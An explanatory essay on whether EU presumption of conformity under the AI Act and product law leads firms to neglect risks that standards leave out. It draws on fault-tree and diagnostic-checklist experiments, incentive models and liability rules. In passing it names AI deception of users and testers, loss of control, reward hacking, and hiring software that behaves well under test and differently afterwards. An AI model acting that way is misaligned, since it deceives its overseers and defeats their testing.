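# How presumption of conformity can crowd out attention to unlisted AI risks

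## What is presumption of conformity, and how could it narrow a firm's attention?

Presumption of conformity is a rule of European Union product law. When a product meets a technical standard that the EU has officially cited, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The rule has long applied to goods such as machines, toys and medical devices. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies the same rule to AI.

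The rule spares firms and inspectors a good deal of argument. But a standard can cover only the hazards, or potential sources of harm, that its writers thought of, and a firm that earns legal protection by following the standard may see little reason to look for others. In AI, these might include deception, where a system produces false beliefs in its users, developers or testers in a way that serves some objective, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system.

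An unlisted risk is one that the applicable standard does not name or set a specific requirement for, even if a general legal duty covers it. Crowding out happens when the reward for dealing with listed risks reduces attention to unlisted ones.

### From a legal duty to a CE mark

EU product laws of this type set essential requirements, which are broad safety duties that are binding whether or not a standard exists. The laws contain few technical specifications. As Gornet and Maxwell explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), the legislation sets the goals and harmonised standards define how to reach them.

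Suppose a firm designs a garden log splitter, in which a hydraulic ram drives a log against a steel wedge. The law requires that moving parts not injure the user and that the machine not catch fire. Both requirements are clear, but neither sets a maximum speed for the ram.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore asks a standards body to fill in the detail. The three bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, are private associations whose experts come from companies, research institutes and public bodies. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the strict conventions they follow in drafting. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A table called Annex Z shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and independent consultants examine it before the national standards bodies vote. In the splitter standard,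 for example, Annex Z links a clause requiring a two-handed control to the duty on moving parts, and a clause on leaking petrol to the duty on fire.

Even after the vote, the standard has no special legal force until the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, often months or years later. Practitioners get this wrong so often that Adam Leon Smith wrote *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* to correct them. He points out that the standards bodies could, in theory, adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". By citing a standard, the Commission states that the text does what it is meant to do.

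The firm builds the splitter to the standard, assembles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which allows the machine to be sold throughout the EU. (For some products, an outside assessor, known as a notified body, has to check first.) If an inspector asks whether the two-handed control is good enough, the firm can point to the clause instead of defending its design from first principles. The presumption shifts the burden of proof, but, as Bisconti and Galisai note, the firm still has the same duty.

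Suppose the firm then releases a battery-powered model. The committee had petrol engines in mind and wrote nothing about batteries. The firm clearly still has a legal duty to prevent fire, but its file already looks complete, so people there might not ask about the battery. We can't predict from the legal text whether they will, because that depends on the people and the organisation.

The firm could also have ignored the standard. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and a maker may show by other means that its product meets the essential requirements. Gornet and Maxwell say this is difficult, if not impossible, for firms that want to stay competitive. They cite *Fra.bo*, a 2012 case before the EU's Court of Justice, as showing that the extra cost and time of any other route can make a standard binding in practice. The AI Act applies its strictest product rules to high-risk AI systems, such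 as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Providers of some of these systems may assess their own product instead of submitting it to a third party if they apply harmonised standards, which gives them another reason to do so.

### How far the presumption reaches

The AI Act's version of the rule is in the first paragraph of the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. It applies to high-risk AI systems, for which the requirements concern risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also applies to general-purpose AI models, which have separate obligations.

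Article 40(1) sets three conditions for the presumption of conformity. The system or model must conform to a standard or part of one, the standard's reference must be published in the Official Journal, and the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A provider that follows a standard on record keeping therefore gets no presumption on human oversight, and if a standard covers only part of a requirement, the provider must prove conformity with the rest itself. Annex Z maps the standard to the requirements it covers. Bisconti and Galisai call this mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity" and warn that a vague one weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

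Nothing in the text supports the idea that a standard replaces the law. The presumption can also be rebutted, and authorities can still act against compliant products that turn out to be dangerous.

The EU's general law on consumer goods, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), uses slightly different wording that matters for unlisted risks. It applies wherever more specific product laws leave a gap, which is why EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, calls it a "safety net" in *Regulation 2023/988/EU*. Article 5 allows firms to sell only safe products. Article 7 presumes a product safe if it conforms to a cited European standard, but only "as far as the risks and risk categories covered by those standards are concerned". Where the presumption does not apply, Article 8 lists other factors for judging safety, including the state of the art, the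 opinion of expert committees and what consumers can reasonably expect. Article 9 requires every manufacturer to carry out an internal risk analysis before sale, even if it follows a standard.

The consumer law limits the presumption to the risks a standard covers, while the AI Act limits it to the legal requirements a standard covers. In the battery example, a standard that deals only with leaking petrol gives no presumption about battery fires under the consumer law's wording, because no clause covers that risk. Under wording like the AI Act's, the firm could argue that it is presumed to meet the requirement on fire, because it met the standard and Annex Z lists that requirement as covered.

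The argument is stronger when the requirement is itself a duty to look for risks. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management system that identifies known and foreseeable risks. A cited standard might set out how to run one, with an Annex Z that maps it to the whole of that duty. A company that makes hiring software could follow every step without anyone on the team considering that the software might behave well under test and differently afterwards. The provider could argue that, because the standard covered the requirement, the presumption extends to the search that missed the problem. A court might reply that missing a foreseeable risk is the kind of evidence that rebuts a presumption. Article 40(1) leaves room for both answers, and a cautious provider would not rely on the one in its favour. Still, the phrase "to the extent" does less to protect attention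 to unlisted risks in the AI Act than the parallel phrase does in the consumer law.

### Hazards, tests and ways of searching

How much a standard could narrow anyone's attention depends on what sort of standard it is.

- **A list of hazards** names what can go wrong. For the splitter it might run: crushing by the ram, flying splinters, leaking petrol.
- **A list of tests or controls** goes straight to the remedy. The machine shall have a two-handed control; it shall stay upright on a slope of ten degrees.
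- **A process for finding hazards** tells the firm how to look. It shall describe each use and each foreseeable misuse, record the hazards it finds, choose measures, judge the residual risk (what remains after those measures) and start again when the design changes.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer drew a related distinction for regulation in general, between rules that direct a firm to plan for a public goal and the more traditional technology-based and performance-based rules. The two-handed control is technology-based and the slope test is performance-based. The process standard corresponds to the planning rules, which they called management-based regulation. They concluded from case studies in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that this kind of regulation can work well.

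An engineer given a list of hazards may stop looking after checking the last one. A list of tests or controls could narrow attention further, because a firm can pass every test without asking which hazard it addresses. This depends on the test, though. A machine that has to stay upright on a slope must do so whatever might tip it over, including causes that nobody on the committee imagined, while a requirement to fit a guard or switch is narrower.

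A process standard requires a firm to search for hazards, but it can still narrow that search in at least two ways. First, the search can become paperwork, with the firm producing the required record of hazards and the assessor checking only that it exists. Second, a list of hazards can return in the form of examples meant to aid thought. In their sketch of how risk management for AI could work, Bisconti and Galisai propose scenarios that build on known classes of failure, such as misuse of tools and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend. They want firms to refresh their collections of stress tests periodically, so they have seen the problem. Without that refreshing, a process standard with good examples would gradually turn into a list of hazards.

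According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. The same distinction applies within a standard, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If a sentence states only that firms should also consider hazards beyond those listed, a firm can disregard it without losing the presumption. For an open-ended search to count, the standard's writers have to phrase it as a requirement that an assessor can check. That is hard to do when nobody can specify in advance what the search should find.

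### Where the worry comes from

People were complaining about the effect of detailed safety rules on attention long before anyone regulated AI. The best-known complaint came from a committee that the British government appointed in 1970 to review safety at work, when about 1,000 people a year were dying there. Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, led it. Payne (2018), *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, supplied the committee's 1972 report in full to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The committee's first complaint was that there was too much law. Nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules supported nine groups of statutes. Regulations from 1903 on cutting files by hand were still in force, and those for chemical works dated from 1922, before the modern petrochemical industry existed.

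The Robens committee thought this mass of rules had "an unfortunate and all-pervading psychological effect". People had come to see safety as primarily a matter of detailed instructions from outside agencies, and left it to those agencies. Robens had already made the point more sharply in his own book, which Ashton quotes in *Reflections on Robens* (2022). He wrote that under the existing law employers "have their attention constantly directed to the minimum requirements", which is very close to the claim about crowding out.

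The Robens committee had evidence that about four-fifths of reported factory accidents were "common accidents", such as falls and injuries from handling materials, and that perhaps one in six of these involved a breach of a specific regulation. Inspectors had also watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966 and attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents (19%) to clear breaches. These figures show that the rules missed most of what was hurting people, but not that the rules made anyone less careful about the rest. The inspectors blamed habits of work, untidy sites and human error, and thought that more regulations would not have helped.

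The psychological claim has weaker origins than its fame suggests. In *Accidents and Apathy*, the historian Chris Sirrs uses the committee's background papers to trace the passage to the Factory Inspectorate. Within six months, the committee had seen the Inspectorate's view that detailed law might inhibit self-help, in almost the same words the report later used. The trade unions, by contrast, wanted to keep specific rules because general duties are harder to enforce, and they blamed the trouble on low fines and too few inspectors. Sirrs finds that the committee quickly dismissed their case.

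He also describes a case that counts somewhat against the theory. In the 1960s the employers' confederation opposed a law on workplace safety committees, arguing that compulsion would encourage firms to meet the legal requirement but not exceed it. Voluntary progress was poor. In 1966 the Ministry of Labour threatened to legislate, and by 1969 the number of safety committees had risen by 69%, from 5,826 to 9,847. The prospect of a rule made firms do more of what the ministry had named, but nobody counted what happened to the things it hadn't named.

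The Robens argument also fits the EU model imperfectly. Robens criticised compulsory rules enforced by inspectors, and proposed instead a single Act with general duties, supported by codes of practice and voluntary standards. On paper, the EU's essential requirements and harmonised standards are already close to this. Someone who cites Robens against presumption of conformity therefore has to argue that the legal benefit of following a voluntary standard makes it work like the compulsory rules he opposed. Robens did not make that argument, though Gornet and Maxwell's account of how hard it is to compete without the standards gives it some support.

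The American counterpart is *Going by the Book*, a 1982 book by Bardach and Kagan that drew on extensive interviews with agency officials and regulated businesses. They argued that regulation succeeds best when officials apply it flexibly rather than legalistically, and they gave a chapter to what they called the perverse effects of legalism. They wrote mainly about how enforcers behave, and an inspector who insists on the letter of a rule is a different problem from a firm that uses compliance with it as a defence. The two could occur together, because firms will learn to prepare only for the clauses if inspectors ask about nothing else.

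Both works present the judgements of experienced people who had spent a long time listening. Neither measured how hard firms looked for hazards with and without a set of rules.

### What would have to be true

The claim that presumption of conformity crowds out attention to unlisted risks runs together four separate statements, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The list is incomplete: some risk that matters is missing from the standard.
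2. The firm treats the list as complete.
3. The firm searches less for unlisted risks than it would have done without the presumption.
4. Harm follows, or people are exposed to a risk that a fuller search would have caught.

The list's incompleteness is the easiest to establish, and for a new technology it can almost be assumed. Interviews, internal documents and technical files can help show whether a firm treats the list as complete. The last statement includes exposure as well as harm because some harms are rare or slow. For example, it is worth finding out that ten thousand splitters have untested batteries before one catches fire.

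The statement about reduced search is the hardest to establish because it contains a comparison. Crowding out means that a firm puts less effort into finding unlisted hazards when the presumption is on offer than it would have without it, and nobody can observe both levels of effort for one firm at one time. It is also not obvious which way the difference should go. A standard saves engineers from having to work out for themselves how to guard a ram, and some of them may use that time to look for hazards elsewhere, such as in the battery.

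An accident in a compliant product proves little about whether presumption of conformity crowded out attention, because other failures can lead to the same accident. Suppose a battery-powered splitter that carries the CE mark catches fire. It would be crowding out if the engineers left the battery untested because the file looked finished, but would have tested it had there been no standard. But the firm may have been small, with no employees who understood batteries, and would have missed the hazard anyway. Or the engineers may have found the hazard, discussed it and wrongly decided that the risk was acceptable.

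Even records of many accidents give limited evidence of whether a standard narrows firms' attention. If nearly every maker follows the standard, nearly every accident will involve a compliant product, whatever the standard does to anyone's attention. The proportion of accidents caused by unlisted hazards can also mislead. Suppose there are a hundred splitter accidents a year, eighty from listed hazards and twenty from unlisted ones, and a good standard cuts the eighty to ten. Unlisted hazards still cause twenty accidents, but their share has risen from a fifth to two-thirds. The share rose because the standard prevented seventy accidents from listed hazards, not because everybody stopped thinking about unlisted ones.

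Testing whether presumption of conformity narrows a firm's attention would require comparing firms that face the same list of risks with and without that legal reward. Great Britain offers a rough comparison. Under the British government's guidance, *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025), goods that follow EU harmonised standards and rely on the CE mark get no presumption of conformity with the British product regulations. But a firm that sells the same product in the EU and Great Britain will design it once, with the EU's rules in mind.

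The delay before citation offers a more promising way to test this. A finished standard is available for some months or years without a presumption of conformity. The presumption begins when the Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard. If firms' hazard files covered unlisted risks less thoroughly after that date, the presumption would be a plausible cause, because the standard's text would not have changed. However, firms that expect the citation may adjust early, in which case comparing the files before and after it would understate the presumption's effect.

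## Do people overlook hazards that a list leaves out?

Testing whether people notice gaps in a list is much easier than testing how a legal reward affects a firm's search for risks, which requires access to firms. A psychologist can remove items from a list and see whether people notice. In *Fault Trees*, a reprint of a 1978 paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) did this with a list of reasons a car might fail to start.

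A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a complex system could fail. The failure goes at the top, with the main categories of cause below it and more specific causes under each category. Fault trees matter most for technologies like nuclear power, where accidents are too rare to estimate the risk by counting them. But someone has to decide which branches to draw, and a reader of the finished tree cannot see the ones left out.

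### The car that would not start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment with three groups. One group of 93 people saw a full tree with a category called "all other problems" and six named categories: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A second group, of 29 students, saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third, of 26, saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

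Every participant imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and estimated how many of those delays each category caused. They read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", and that the last category was there for that reason.

People who saw the full tree put 7.8 of the 100 delays under "all other problems". They put 39 under the three branches that the second group never saw (19.5 for the starting system, 14.4 for ignition and 5.1 for mischief). If the students in the second group had allowed for what was missing, they would have put 46.8 delays under "all other problems", but they put 14.0 there. The branches missing from the third group's tree had accounted for 53.3 delays (26.4 for the battery, 19.3 for fuel and 7.6 for the engine), so that group should have put 61.1 under "all other problems" but put 22.7 there.

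| Who judged which tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have reached | Part of the missing share that arrived there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

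If the second group had forgotten the missing branches altogether, they would have divided the 100 delays among the four remaining categories in the old proportions, giving the battery 43.2 and "all other problems" 12.8. Their actual averages were 43.2 and 14.0, so the students answered almost exactly as if the missing causes, including ignition problems, did not exist.

A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. The added finding matters more for safety because it suggests that a short list of hazards may make the whole product look safer than a longer list would, as well as leading readers to misjudge which hazard is the largest.

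Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how the tree presented the causes it included. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some branches made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made that cause seem more important. If the same holds for standards, a committee that gives petrol leaks two clauses when one would be enough makes petrol seem a larger share of the danger and all other hazards a smaller one.

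The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but the difference was larger than that suggests. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to the catch-all, compared with 16% for the students. A mechanic who had forgotten the missing branches would have put 9.7 delays there, while the mechanics actually put 21.5 on average. These numbers are rough because the groups had only 13 and 16 people. Experience still seems to have helped a good deal, but the mechanics left more than half of the missing share unaccounted for.

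### Why the missing causes stay missing

Three explanations are possible, and they have different implications for standards.

People tend to judge a cause likely when examples of it come easily to mind, which psychologists call availability. A branch on the page prompts those examples, so leaving it out can make its causes seem less likely. Another possible explanation is ambiguity. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could belong under "battery" or "starting system", so someone who sees no "starting system" branch may file it under "battery" without overlooking anything. The last explanation is the tree's credibility, since readers may reasonably assume that whoever drew it included the causes that matter.

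If people overlooked unlisted hazards mainly because the list seemed credible, the standard's writers could easily reduce that trust by stating clearly that the list is incomplete. Such a warning does much less if the reason is availability, because it doesn't bring the missing hazard to mind.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the tree's cover story was, had people generate causes of a fault to isolate availability, and separately had people sort causes into categories to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever the causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although the subjects had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree should contain. This fits the car experiment, where most of the effect remained even when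 people were plainly warned that the list was incomplete.

The result on credibility may not hold for standards, because a harmonised standard's official backing is a stronger reason for trust than a laboratory cover story. An engineer has much better grounds than a student looking at a diagram for thinking "they would have mentioned batteries if batteries mattered". That trust could mislead the engineer in a way that Russo and Kolzow's experiment would not have detected.

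Doctors make the same mistake with diagnoses. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined average of 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

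The doctors' shortfall was smaller than the students' shortfall with the car. The doctors plainly knew that something was missing, and they knew about appendicitis. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the gap to both memory and attention, because naming a possibility can remind people of it and can also give it more weight when they have already thought of it.

They then asked 148 medical students whether to order a CT scan of the head for a patient with fever, a headache and a long history of lupus. The students all read the same description except for its last sentence. For half of them, it said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the rest, it also named four more serious conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. In the first group, 20% chose a scan, compared with 32% in the second. Because a CT scan is a way of looking for something, this experiment comes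 closer than the others to showing that a short list can make people search less.

### When a checklist helps

All of these experiments compare a short list with a longer one. But a firm's alternative to an incomplete standard might be no list at all, and the evidence on that comparison looks different.

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to different ways of diagnosing six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students could order any of 30 tests for each patient. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had a prompt to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The remaining students had the same prompt and a checklist of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for three of their six patients. The researchers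 told these students that the right diagnosis might not be on the checklist.

The control group was right 49% of the time and the prompted group 53%. Students with a checklist were right 75% of the time when it included the correct diagnosis, a large improvement over the control group, and 43% when it did not. The drop from 49% to 43% could easily be chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss of as much as 15 percentage points.

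Kämmer and colleagues also recorded how the students searched, and found evidence that an incomplete list does not stop people from looking. Students whose checklist lacked the right answer ordered about as many tests as the control group, 23 against 24, and spent longer on each patient, 4 minutes 20 seconds against 2 minutes 59. They included the correct diagnosis among their own ideas 66% of the time, compared with 69% for students who had only the prompt. But they were more confident than the control group, averaging 68 against 59 on a scale from 10 to 100, even though they were no more accurate. A firm with an incomplete list of hazards might likewise search as thoroughly as before but be too sure of what it found.

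These averages also give a rough estimate of how complete a list needs to be. If it contains the right answer for a fraction *q* of patients, accuracy with the list is 0.75*q* + 0.43(1 − *q*), which equals the control group's 0.49 when *q* is about 0.19. So the checklist would improve average accuracy once it covered more than roughly one patient in five, even if the drop for the others is real. Most technical standards presumably cover far more than that, but only the patients whose illness is on the list benefit.

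Other medical studies of checklists disagree with one another. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, cite earlier experiments in which clinicians, whatever their expertise, made fewer errors when they reviewed their diagnoses with a checklist. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, describes two Canadian cardiology studies in which checklists improved accuracy and another study in which a symptom checklist made no difference. In *Diagnostic Errors*, trainee surgeons made about as many mistakes with a list of possible diagnoses as without one.

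Checklists probably look better in medicine than in product design, because each simulated patient had one right answer and a student who found it on the list could stop. An engineer has to find every serious hazard in a machine, and any hazard missed is just as dangerous however many others are found.

### Getting people to think of more causes

If availability explains the fault-tree effect, thinking of more causes should weaken it. In 1988, Dubé-Rioux and Russo replicated the effect with professional managers and found that it shrank when people generated further causes before judging.

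Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tried something similar with 32 men at a search-and-rescue conference, who had helped to plan about 26 searches on average. They looked at a map of a forest where a deer hunter had gone missing and estimated the chance that he was inside a marked search area, or somewhere in the "rest of the world". Half of them then went through five ways he could have left the area, while the other half went through five segments inside it. When everyone estimated again, the estimated chance that he was outside the area had risen by about four points in the first group and fallen by nearly three in the second. The effect was modest, and only 11 of the 32 planners became surer of the possibility they had just gone through. Planners with more experience were no less likely to show this effect.

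Even a modest error at the start can take a long time to correct. Search planners use Bayes' theorem to update their estimates after each failed search. Suppose one sweep of the area has an even chance of finding the hunter if he is there. A team that started with a 20% chance that he was outside the area should raise it to 33% after one failed sweep, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) is a third. A team that started at 5% should raise it only to about 10%, and will probably go on searching the same woods. Hill reports that the most common reason lost people are found late is that they had left the search area and planners were slow to extend it.

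Hill's experimenters pointed out the five exits on the map, and Redelmeier and colleagues supplied the extra diagnoses, so neither study shows whether people can identify missing items themselves. A firm with an unlisted hazard needs its own people to identify it, and the evidence that they can is weaker. The 1988 study of managers supports the idea, but the Berlin study of prompted students supports it much less, because writing down their ideas raised the students' accuracy only from 49% to 53%, which could be chance. They listed about four diagnoses each, roughly as many as people in earlier studies had thought of without a prompt. Kämmer and colleagues suggest that the instruction was too general and might have worked better if it had explained how to generate alternatives or asked for a certain number. A clause telling firms to consider other hazards would have the same weakness.

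### From the laboratory to the firm

The second of the four statements that make up the crowding-out claim is that a firm treats the list as complete. The experiments support a limited version of this statement. People who judge an incomplete list usually give too little weight to what is missing, and neither a warning nor long experience fully corrects this. Several differences between a laboratory and a company affect how far these results apply to firms.

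The items missing from the lists were familiar. Drivers know about flat batteries, and doctors know about appendicitis. So the effect concerns hazards that people know about but fail to think of, as the makers of the log splitter might with battery fires, rather than hazards that nobody in the firm has heard of. For AI, this suggests that the same omission could matter more in some firms than in others. A small company that builds hiring software on another firm's model might need a standard to remind it of deception, while a laboratory with its own researchers working on deception hardly would.

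The people who write the lists are as prone to overlooking hazards as their readers. Slovic and colleagues collected cases in which technical experts had overlooked a way that a disaster could happen. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for separate safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.

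Firms also have advantages that the students and mechanics lacked. The subjects worked alone, in one sitting, from a diagram they were given. A design team works for months, builds prototypes, hears from suppliers and reads complaints. The battery is on the splitter's parts list whether or not the standard mentions it. A team also needs only one member to think of the battery and speak up, whereas an experiment averages its subjects' answers. That advantage shrinks if everyone on the team prepares by reading the same standard.

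Finally, nobody in these studies had a legal stake in the answer. The mechanics gained no legal protection by completing the tree, and no customer could sue them for forgetting a branch. None of the experiments varied what people stood to gain by stopping at the end of the list, so they cannot show whether presumption of conformity strengthens or weakens the tendency to overlook unlisted hazards.

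## Do firms gain by stopping at the end of the list?

A firm that meets every clause of a standard and looks for no other hazards saves staff time and still gets the presumption of conformity. Whether it gains overall depends on what else its staff could do with that time and on what happens to the firm if an unlisted hazard injures someone.

### Rewarding one task out of two

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents thought teachers would then neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) used the dispute in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to introduce a model of how people divide their effort when an employer can measure only part of their work.

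An employee puts effort *t*₁ into a task that the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one that the employer cannot. The wage is a fixed sum plus a reward, *a*₁, for each unit of measured performance. The employee works at each task until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. In a simple version of the model, those two conditions are:

*a*₁ = *t*₁ + *g t*₂

*a*₂ = *t*₂ + *g t*₁

Here *a*₂ stands for whatever reason the employee has to do the unmeasured task anyway. (Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some creative thinking even if nobody pays them extra for it.) The number *g*, between −1 and 1, shows how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other. Solving for the unmeasured task gives:

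*t*₂ = (*a*₂ − *g a*₁) / (1 − *g*²)

If the tasks compete for the same hours, *g* is positive, and a higher reward for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, *g* is negative, and the same reward increases effort on both.

For a firm that follows a harmonised standard, dealing with listed risks is the measured task and looking for unlisted risks is the unmeasured one. An inspector can see whether a log splitter has a two-handed control, but can hardly tell how hard anyone looked for hazards that the standard leaves out. The presumption raises *a*₁, so the model predicts crowding out only if *g* is positive, and the legal text doesn't show whether it is.

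Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best not to reward the measured task at all. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder to remodel a house and can check whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful and helpful. If a job done without care is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. In product law, this would be an argument for offering no presumption when open search is indispensable and nobody can check it. But the result depends on the builder being content, on a fixed wage, to divide the time as the owner asks. A firm has its own profits to consider, so it would still care how its engineers spend their time even if the presumption were withdrawn.

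### A safety team with 100 days

Suppose the firm that makes log splitters has a safety team with 100 staff-days to spend on a new model. The first day spent on listed risks saves the firm €1,200 by avoiding accidents, recalls and arguments. Each further day saves €10 less than the one before, because the team deals with the worst problems first. The first day spent on unlisted risks saves €800, and the savings fall at the same rate.

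If the team spends *L* days on listed risks, it has 100 − *L* left for unlisted ones. The firm does best when the next day would be worth the same on either:

1,200 − 10*L* = 800 − 10(100 − *L*)

This gives 70 days on listed risks and 30 on unlisted ones, and the next day on either would be worth €500. If the presumption adds €200 to the value of each day on listed risks, the left-hand side becomes 1,400 − 10*L*, and the team spends 80 days on listed risks and 20 on unlisted ones. The team has cut its search for unlisted risks by a third, although nobody at the firm decided that those risks were unimportant.

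The result reverses if work on the standard pays for things that also help with open search. To meet the standard, the firm might need sensors, a test rig and a technician to use them, all of which work equally well on hazards that the standard does not name. Suppose they double what a day of open search can cover. Then *U* days of search cover as much as 2*U* did before, and the next day is worth 2(800 − 20*U*). The firm does best when this equals the value of another day on listed risks, which happens at 76 days on listed risks and 24 on unlisted ones. Those 24 days cover as much as 48 did before, so search now covers 60% more than it did originally. Tools that made each day of search only about 27% more productive would be enough to cancel the loss.

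Extra staff can have the same effect. If work on the standard leads the firm to fund 30 more staff-days, the team spends 95 days on listed risks and 35 on unlisted ones. It needs 20 extra days to keep its time on unlisted risks from falling.

The presumption could also reduce work on listed risks. Part of the value of that work is that it prepares the team to defend the design to an inspector. Suppose the standard takes 60 days to follow, and any further day on listed risks is worth €200 less than it would be without the presumption, because the team no longer has to defend the design. The team then stops at 60 days and spends 40 days on unlisted risks.

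| Situation | Days on listed risks | Days on unlisted risks | Search for unlisted risks, measured in original days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Presumption adds €200 to each listed day | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Presumption adds €200, and tools double what a day of search covers | 76 | 24 | 48 |
| Presumption adds €200, and the team gains 30 days | 95 | 35 | 35 |
| Presumption saves argument after 60 listed days | 60 | 40 | 40 |

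The last row assumes that the team keeps the time it saves. A manager might instead cut the team to 80 days because the standard has made the job quicker. The team would still need 60 days for the standard, leaving 20 for everything else.

Adding €200 to every day of listed work is also artificial, because a firm gets the presumption for meeting the standard, not for each day worked. If the standard takes 70 days or fewer, the team in the example already meets it, and the presumption doesn't change how it divides its time. If the standard takes 80 days, the team has to move ten days from search to listed work, giving up search worth €5,500 for listed work worth €4,500. The firm would gain from the move if the presumption were worth more to it than the €1,000 difference. So the standards most likely to crowd out search are those that ask for somewhat more listed work than a firm would otherwise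 do.

### What liability adds

Firms have to consider lawsuits from injured customers as well as inspections. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 liability law, treats software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law.

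Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than EU or national law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the article lists, and the relevant safety requirements are only one of those nine. Compliance can therefore help a firm's case, but it does not by itself defeat a claim. Under Article 10, if the injured person shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product is defective, and the firm has to prove otherwise.

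So if a battery-powered splitter burns its owner, the firm cannot end the case by pointing to the CE mark. It would need one of the defences in Article 11, two of which are relevant here.

A firm is not liable if the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". This defence would protect a manufacturer that was legally required to include a dangerous feature. It would be hard to use for an unlisted hazard, because harmonised standards are voluntary, and a standard that does not cover batteries does not require anyone to fit an untested one.

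A firm also escapes liability if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. Because this standard is objective, it depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not on whether the firm knew of it, so a firm gains nothing by failing to look. A company whose AI system behaved well in testing but dangerously afterwards would struggle to use this defence if published methods could have exposed the difference.

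In the example of the safety team, if liability adds €200 to the value of each day spent searching for unlisted risks, it exactly cancels the presumption's €200, and the team returns to its earlier split of 70 days and 30 days.

Liability will rarely cancel the gain so neatly. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Someone unfairly rejected by hiring software has no claim under it unless the rejection causes one of those kinds of damage. Claims also normally expire after ten years. Liability therefore gives firms the most reason to address hazards that hurt identifiable people fairly soon, such as battery fires, and less reason to address diffuse or slow harm.

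Liability could even discourage some kinds of search. Article 9 of the directive lets a court order a firm to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. A memo in which engineers identified a hazard and decided to accept it would help the claimant, so a nervous manager might prefer that nobody write it. If the firm refused to hand over an existing memo, the court would presume a defect. Finding and fixing the hazard is safer for the firm, but managers may not see it that way.

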